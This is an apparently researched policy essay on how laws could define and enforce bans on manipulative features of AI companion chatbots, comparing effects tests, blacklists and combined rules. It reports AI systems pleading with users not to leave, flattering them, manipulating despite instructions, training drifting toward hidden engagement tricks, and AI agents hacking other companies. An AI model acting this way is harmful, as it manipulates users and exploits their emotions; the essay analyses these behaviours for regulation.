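Several laws already give authorities access to evidence, though none was written for AI manipulation cases. EU consumer authorities can demand relevant documents and data and can make test purchases under a false identity. Data protection authorities can demand the personal data a company processes. In the United States, section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer detailed questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they made money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they tested for harm to children. The FTC can also issue subpoenas. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 over unrelated safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

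The AI Act's strongest powers apply to the developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate those models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission may also interview staff, and it lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks it will watch (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). A small companion app that rents its model from a larger company would mostly escape these powers, even though its own instructions produce the plea. National authorities would have to use their ordinary powers to demand documents from it.

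Character.AI's bankruptcy has shown how sensitive the logs are. The company planned to sell the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions objected. Officials could use the same chats to count how often the company's characters pleaded with children, but if they searched the chats themselves, they would have to read children's private conversations. It would be better for the authority to write the search, have the company run it under supervision, and receive only the counts and a small sample with names removed.

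### Who has to prove what

Lawmakers can make the regulator prove that a feature affected users, make the company prove that its product is safe, or treat a named practice as unlawful unless the company can justify it.

The first option is the usual one, and it protects companies from fines based on guesswork. It suits large, visible effects. For small ones, the regulator has to run experiments like DeepMind's or obtain the company's own tests, so a company can benefit from not testing its product.

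Requiring the company to prove that its product is safe, as medicines law does, puts the work on the party that has the data. A company cannot prove that a language model will never plead with a user to stay, so the law would need a threshold. If the law allowed a plea in no more than one goodbye in 1,000, a company could show with 95% confidence that it complied by simulating about 3,000 goodbyes and finding no pleas, which software could do quickly. But the company would choose the simulated users and the judge that decides what counts as a plea. The regulator should probably write the test itself and keep the exact conversations secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass it.

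Under the third option, the regulator has to prove only that the practice occurred, and an audit like the one by De Freitas and colleagues might be enough. This takes much less work, but the rule has to allow exceptions. If a user in despair writes a goodbye that sounds final, a chatbot should ask her to stay and talk. A flat ban on discouraging people from leaving would prohibit that message too, while a presumption that the practice is manipulative would let the company explain it.

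EU product liability law already contains a version of this approach. Under a directive that covers products sold after 9 December 2026, including software, a court must presume that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. The company can rebut the presumption. The directive covers compensation for injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, so it would not help a user who only lost sleep. But lawmakers could apply the same principle to manipulation and presume that a plea works if the company has destroyed its tests. For practices as common as the plea, a rebuttable presumption seems the best of these choices, because each side can get the evidence it needs to meet its burden.

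### The cases so far

Authorities and families have brought several cases against companion apps, but mostly under laws that don't target manipulation. Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika from using Italians' data in February 2023 and later fined its developer €5 million. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that the fine was for breaches of the GDPR, including inadequate age checks. In July 2026 the same authority fined Character.AI's owner €158,000. The grounds listed in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* included a deficient privacy notice, a late risk assessment and weak protection for minors. The authority could establish most of these failings from documents, without deciding whether any character had manipulated anyone.

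Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026, alleging that the product encourages suicide, isolation and "psychological manipulation". The complaint also alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young people and collected children's data without their parents' consent. Those claims are easier to prove, because the state can compare the advertisements with what the app did. The state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the allegations.

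Other states investigated the company after a 2024 lawsuit over the death of a boy who had used the app. They identified potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. Settlements may compensate families, but they end the cases without a judgment on whether the chatbots manipulated the people who died.

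Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (company notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). In December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had bid more than $32 million, as the buyer of the app and its models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and the states warned that a new owner could reverse this. A company may therefore be sold during the years a regulator spends proving its case, whereas a rule that applies to the product would also bind the new owner.

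### The AI Act's manipulation ban

No authority appears to have applied the AI Act's manipulation ban to a product by early December 2026, 22 months after the ban took effect. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Act's first test as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act even covers those incidents.

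The ban may be useful despite the lack of cases. Some companies may have dropped features because of it, and national authorities are still new to enforcing it. But nobody has yet tested in court what counts as a manipulative technique or how much harm is significant, so a company unsure whether its goodnight message is lawful has only the Commission's guidelines to go by.

The Act's newer ban on AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent may produce a decision sooner. It took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An authority can start with the image and ask the person in it whether they consented, without having to measure anyone's judgement or show significant harm.

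## Three ways to define manipulative AI features, compared on the same cases

Lawmakers who do not want to wait for the first judgment on the AI Act's manipulation ban could write a new rule. The history of loot boxes suggests an argument against building that rule as an element-based test:

1. When a law restricts a profitable feature, companies make the cheapest change that takes the feature outside the law and keeps the revenue.
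2. If a definition applies only when every element is present, removing one element is enough.
3. An AI developer can change its product's behaviour by editing the model's instructions or retraining it, which is quicker than redesigning a game.
4. Companies will therefore escape element-based definitions of manipulation faster than publishers escaped definitions of gambling.

### When companies bother to redesign

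Blizzard's credit bundles in China and Valve's preview boxes in France fit the claim that companies look for an easy way around the rules. But most publishers in Belgium changed nothing, because ignoring the law was even easier.

The game in the earlier example earns an extra €700,000 a year from loot boxes, and a redesign might cost it a tenth of that, or €70,000. If the publisher has a 2.4% chance each year of an €800,000 fine, the expected fine is about €19,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to redesign. A companion app with a turnover of €200 million faces a maximum fine of €35 million under the AI Act. At the same 2.4% chance, the expected fine is €840,000 a year, and many redesigns would cost less than that. Escapes are therefore most likely where companies take enforcement seriously, and if a regulator sees none, companies may not be taking its enforcement seriously.

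### When removing one element works

A company can escape an element-based test by removing an element only if the courts agree that the element is gone. In *Skin in the Game*, Curatola (2026) argues that loot boxes with purely cosmetic contents still involve chance, consideration and a prize or value, and that they also violate the FTC Act. On that reading, making the contents useless in play does not remove any of the three elements.

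Some elements of a definition are also much easier for companies to remove than others. In *Digitalregeln* (2026), a set of comments by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, the law professor Christoph Busch criticizes the rule on trial subscriptions in the proposed Digital Fairness Act. A trial would become a paid contract only if the consumer expressly confirmed this at the end, but the rule covers only free trials. A companion app could avoid it by charging €1 for the first month, whereas game publishers tried to avoid gambling law by removing payment.

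A company can easily change the price of the trial because it earns its money later, from people who forget to cancel. It could not so easily stop relying on their forgetting. Similarly, an AI developer can stop its character from asking unprompted questions about feelings, which takes the product outside New York's definition of an AI companion, and lose little. If a definition instead covered replies that prolong conversations users are trying to end, the developer could escape it only by giving up the longer conversations those replies were meant to produce. The risk of redesign therefore depends less on how many elements a definition has than on whether a company can remove one and keep the profit.

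### How quickly an AI product can change

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users heavily. The company first edited the model's hidden instructions to limit the problem, then restored the previous version within days. A company could change a model just as quickly to get round a law, but the introduction to *Digitalregeln* gives 2030 as the latest date by which the proposed Digital Fairness Act should fully apply.

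Game publishers can also change their products quickly, since most are online services, and Valve could stop players in one country from opening boxes without reissuing the game. Speed is therefore a small difference between game publishers and AI developers. A larger one is that an AI product may get round a rule without anyone planning it. If a developer penalises its model for pleading when users say goodbye but still rewards it for long conversations, training will favour whatever else keeps people talking, and the developer may not know what that is until someone reads the logs.

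This lack of control also makes it risky for a developer to tell its model to stay just inside the law. A publisher that switches off trading knows that its players can no longer trade, but a model may still manipulate after being told not to deceive, as Google DeepMind's researchers found.

Nobody appears to have documented a company changing an AI product to escape a definition of manipulation, so the argument that companies will do this is still a prediction. It is stronger for definitions based on surface details, such as points or particular phrases, than for definitions based on what makes the feature profitable.

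### How a chatbot differs from a loot box

A chatbot that begs a user to stay involves neither a purchase nor a random reward. Nobody set the odds that it will plead, and no animation shows the user a random draw. But the model chooses its words partly at random, so a law that borrowed the element of chance from loot-box rules would cover every sentence it writes.

The missing payment matters for remedies as well as definitions. A publisher can show the odds or ask for a parent's consent before a player pays, and a court can order a refund afterwards. A user who stays for another ten minutes has made no payment to refund, but lawmakers can still count her time as a loss. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the impact assessment for the proposed Digital Fairness Act estimates the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses each year, including the value of lost time.

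A chatbot also writes its replies for one person. A published drop rate normally describes the same loot box for every buyer, while two users of the same companion chatbot may have entirely different conversations. A rule for chatbots must therefore describe replies that the chatbot has not yet written.

Loot boxes and AI assistants also differ in intent, because a publisher decides what its boxes contain, but a developer may not have wanted its assistant to flatter anyone. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, finds a related gap in the KIDS Act, the Commission's child-safety proposal. The Act would regulate how chatbots behave towards minors, but its main article on companions does not expressly address training, which may be what makes a chatbot agreeable and empathic.

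Free-speech law probably protects conversation more strongly than a paid draw. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech and struck down a California ban on selling violent ones to minors. A loot-box rule can largely avoid that problem by regulating the sale, but a ban on chatbots pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye regulates the words themselves. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a boy's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech.

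Because of these differences, payment, chance and intent are poor elements for an AI rule, and a list of forbidden phrases would be open to legal challenge in the United States. Companies would still have a reason to look for ways around the rule.

### Three model definitions

The definitions here are illustrations and not the text of any law.

**Effects test (illustration).** A provider breaks the law if its AI service uses a deceptive or manipulative technique that impairs a user's judgement, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and causes her significant harm.

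**Blacklist (illustration).** A provider must not run an AI service that does any of the following:

- answers a user who is leaving by expressing sadness, loneliness or hurt, unless she seems to be in danger
- gives users points, images or other items at unpredictable intervals
- takes away a reward because a user has missed a day
- recommends a product in return for payment without saying so beside the recommendation

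**Combined rule (illustration).** A provider must not design, train or run an AI service in a way likely to impair users' choices by hiding facts that matter to them or by exploiting their emotions or habits. The four listed practices always break this rule. The regulator may add, change or remove listed practices. A provider must not replace a listed practice with another that works in the same way.

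An authority has to prove all four elements of the effects test. If it has an 80% chance of proving each one, and the chances are independent, it would win about 41% of its cases (0.8⁴). The AI Act's manipulation ban has five elements, so the figure would be 33%. The real figures would be somewhat higher, because evidence that a reply impaired someone's judgement also helps to show that it changed her decision. The combined rule is easier to enforce, because an authority can win under either the general clause or the list, but it also includes every mistake in the list.

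### Six features under each definition

The effects test would not cover a chatbot's ordinary plea to stay when a user says goodbye, because an extra half-minute of chat is not significant harm unless an authority can show that the time adds up over months. The blacklist covers the plea, but it would also cover a chatbot helping a novelist write a scene in which a soldier's wife begs him not to leave, if the novelist typed the soldier's farewell.

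The list covers random pictures of a character but not random bursts of affection, because those are not items. The combined rule's general clause could cover both. The list also wrongly covers a reading app that gives children a surprise badge after some books. Under the effects test, an authority would have a case only if the rewards had led someone into seriously compulsive use.

The definitions disagree more sharply about streaks. An accurate streak counter hides nothing, so the effects test allows even harmful streaks, but the blacklist would ban a streak that gets somebody to practise Spanish. European bodies have avoided this choice by using measures lighter than a ban. The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors recommend that platforms turn streaks off by default for children, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. PEGI has applied new classifications to daily rewards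 since June 2026, according to the law firm's briefing *Games and interactive entertainment*.

A general clause could be used against accurate political argument. Suppose a campaign's chatbot says whom it represents and argues one side with true claims. Neither the effects test nor the blacklist covers it, which seems right. Under the combined rule, an official who disliked the campaign could say that 37 claims in 15 minutes overwhelm people and so impair their choices. The rule needs an exception for true argument by a named speaker. A general assistant that secretly pushed one party's case would not qualify, because it hides a fact that matters.

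Hidden sponsorship suits a list best. A user who overpays €50 for a mattress loses too little to meet the effects test, but an inspector can check whether a notice is missing. The list's wording still matters. EU consumer law already bans undisclosed paid placement in search results, but a company could argue that a chatbot's advice is not a search result. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also require influencers to label each paid communication. However, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes a definition of influencer marketing that depends on traders using "their popularity among their audience", which describes a person with followers better than an assistant.

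Flattery that a model learned in training is the hardest case for a list of banned features. A ban on all praise would be absurd, and a ban on excessive praise would require someone to judge how much praise a business plan deserves. The effects test could cover a user who lost her savings on a plan the assistant had called brilliant, if she could prove that she invested because of the praise. The general clause fits better because it mentions training and requires only a likely effect, but it might also deter developers from letting an assistant encourage a nervous beginner.

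| Feature | Effects test | Blacklist | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plea at goodbye | Misses it, unless harm adds up over months | Covers it; wrongly covers pleas in fiction | Same as the blacklist |
| Unpredictable rewards | Misses all but serious compulsive use | Covers pictures, misses affection; wrongly covers harmless surprises | Covers both; same mistake about surprises |
| Streaks | Misses harmful ones | Covers them; wrongly covers streaks that users want | Same, until the regulator changes the entry |
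| Accurate one-sided political argument | Rightly leaves it alone | Rightly leaves it alone | May wrongly cover it without an exception |
| Undisclosed sponsorship | Misses ordinary losses | Covers it | Covers it |
| Flattery learned in training | Covers only large losses that users can prove | Misses it | Covers it on proof of a likely effect; may wrongly cover encouragement |

The results depend on how each definition is worded. A lower harm threshold would let the effects test cover more cases, and a drafter could exempt fiction from the list.

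### Two redesigns

Suppose the blacklist becomes law and the companion's developer stops its character from sounding sad. The character now says, "Goodnight! Oh, one more thing, but it can wait until you have a minute." In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a teaser like this added about three times as much time to a conversation as a declaration of need, so the ban would have pushed the developer towards a technique that is more effective at prolonging conversations.

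The assistant's developer stops taking a commission on each mattress and instead charges manufacturers an annual fee to appear in the catalogue the assistant chooses from. It doesn't tell users about the fee. It can argue that nobody pays for any particular recommendation.

| Redesign | Effects test | Blacklist | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheerful teaser replaces the sad plea | Misses it, as before | No longer covers it | Covers it as a replacement that works in the same way |
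| An annual listing fee replaces the commission | Misses it, as before | Arguable | Covers it as a hidden fact that matters |

The effects test does no worse on the redesigns, because it hardly covered the original features. Only the combined rule still covers both redesigns, but the authority now also has to prove that the teaser works like the plea, not merely that it appeared afterwards. The developer's own measurements could help. If users leave after the teaser about as quickly as they do after a neutral goodbye, the developer has complied. If they stay as long as they did after the plea, it has found a substitute. The comparison is imperfect, since people may also stay because the character has reminded them of something useful.

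Updating the list would remove the argument, though not quickly. The proposed Digital Fairness Act already takes this approach for interfaces. Dolejš reports that its full blacklist would contain 62 practices, ten of them dark patterns. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions an entry on repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. That entry might cover a character that begged twice but miss one that begged once, very persuasively. The Commission could modify entries as well as add them, which would let it correct a ban that proved too broad.

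### Message, feature or whole service

Each definition must also specify what is assessed. The blacklist covers single messages and features, which are easy to test, but this misses some harms that build up over time. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child that it missed them, promises always to be there and invites them back whenever they feel misunderstood. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the companion and neglect their relationships with other people.

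The proposed KIDS Act would address this by requiring that companions and general chatbots accessible to minors avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers would have to assess the risk before release, and all but small companies would also have to monitor it afterwards. Dependency is hard to distinguish from the ordinary attachment that makes a companion comforting.

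Assessing the whole service can let a feature escape a rule that might cover it on its own, as happened in the Netherlands when the Council of State treated FIFA packs as part of a game of skill. An AI companion's developer could similarly argue that its character pleads in one message out of a hundred and is kind in the other 99. A rule could prevent this defence by letting the authority assess either a feature or a pattern over time, and by stating that good behaviour elsewhere does not excuse a bad feature.

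Lawmakers can sometimes address a harm that builds up over time by regulating a single feature. By default, the proposed KIDS Act would stop AI companions from reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. A regulator can test whether a chatbot remembers earlier conversations far more easily than whether a child has become dependent on it. The safety exception matters because forgetting that a child had mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before would be worse than remembering ordinary personal details.

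### Fair notice

A company should be able to find out in advance whether its product is lawful, especially if a mistake could cost 6% of its turnover. The US Supreme Court set aside penalties against broadcasters in *FCC v. Fox* (2012) because the regulator had not given them fair notice that brief swearing or nudity could break its rules.

The blacklist gives developers the clearest notice of what is banned. The combined rule gives the least, because they must guess both what the general clause covers and which replacements count as working in the same way. Annotators who labelled dark patterns in companion apps disagreed more often than usual about patterns that fitted no established category, and a company's lawyers are unlikely to classify them more consistently.

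One answer is to reserve large fines for listed practices and start with an order under the general clause. The regulator would publish the order so that other companies could learn from it, and would fine anyone who ignored it. The company would also have to give up what the feature earned before the order, which removes the profit without punishing a reasonable mistake. For features that capture attention, the regulator would have to estimate that sum, perhaps from advertising revenue per minute.

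### Persuasion that people want

A user may ask an app to nag her about her physiotherapy, or tell an AI study coach not to let her stop early. The blacklist would treat a guilt-inducing reminder from the study coach the same way as a companion chatbot's plea that it is lonely. An exception could cover pressure that the user specifically asked for and can switch off in one step.

Medical advice is harder, because a patient may need to hear an uncomfortable argument that she did not request. The effects test restricts such advice least, since good advice rarely causes significant harm. A general clause that applies only when a feature hides facts or exploits emotions would also permit most medical advice, but an assistant that described lung cancer vividly to a smoker would come close to violating it. Its developer could reduce the risk by keeping the description accurate and referring the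 smoker to real help.

### The published case for prohibitions

Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, urges the Commission to choose "prohibitions over principles". He argues that companies can litigate for years over whether harm was significant or manipulation material, while users go on being harmed and new features appear. He cites TikTok as evidence. The Commission had opened four investigations into the platform since 2024, but by November 2025 only one had reached a final decision. That decision concerned a programme that paid users for screen time, which TikTok withdrew soon after the investigation began. The features that prompted the original investigation were still there.

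The example supports his point about delay, but it supports his point about drafting less clearly. TikTok gave up the payments although no blacklist named them, probably because it could easily do without a new programme. Its recommendation feed is central to its business, so it would have fought a named ban too, though perhaps for less time. Ströbele Romero reports that the Commission was still criticising the feed in November 2026.

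One of the bans Goutbeek proposes covers AI companions whose advertising model encourages addiction. A company could avoid it by switching to a monthly fee and leaving the character unchanged.

Consumer and digital-rights groups mostly want a list of banned practices backed by a broader rule. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* asks for a general ban on dark patterns, bans on specific ones, and protection regardless of the kind of harm a practice causes. It would also make companies prove compliance once consumers point to possible misconduct. The DSA Observatory supports moving the burden of proof because companies can hide unfair practices in the architecture of a service. That argument is stronger for chatbots than for loot boxes, because outsiders can at least see that a game has a loot box.

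EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) suggests a rule between a ban and a standard. The rule would presume addictive design unfair if it removes the cues that help people stop or uses emotional profiling. A plea at goodbye arguably removes those cues, and a well-informed plea also uses emotional profiling. The presumption would also cover the cheerful teaser, which is meant to undo a decision to stop.

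### The published case for restraint

Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026), in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, warn that badly designed rules could take engaging features away from people who use them responsibly, and that intrusive rules could push vulnerable users to get round them or move to less safe, unregulated services. The think tank CERRE published the report with support or input from members including Apple, Snapchat, Temu, Tencent and TikTok, but the report presents the views as the authors' own. The concern about users getting round the rules has some support from Belgium, where players could get round location blocks on loot boxes. It may be a stronger concern for AI, since people can run open models on their own computers.

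They propose a targeted rule for design features that are persuasive, aim predominantly at engagement and create a risk of overuse or compulsive habits. This is another element-based test, and companies could try to avoid it by disputing "predominantly". A language app's developer would say that its streak aims at learning, which may be true, and a companion's developer would say that the plea aims at a realistic character, which is harder to believe. Companies whose features met all three conditions would have to provide easy controls and safe default settings, and features would be banned outright only in extreme cases.

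The lighter duty makes a broad definition easier to accept. If a regulator wrongly applies it to a streak in a Spanish-learning app, the learner only has to turn the streak back on, whereas under the blacklist she would lose it. But the lighter duty would be too weak for a character that claims to suffer when she leaves, because that claim is dishonest whatever the default setting.

*Digital Fairness in the EU*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports explicit bans on misleading interfaces but opposes design mandates and compulsory age checks. On this view, the law should prohibit specific practices and leave other design choices to companies. That suits hidden sponsorship and false claims of suffering, since a company can stop both without a regulator redesigning its product. It is less useful against flattery, which may only be fixable by changing how the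 developer trains the model.
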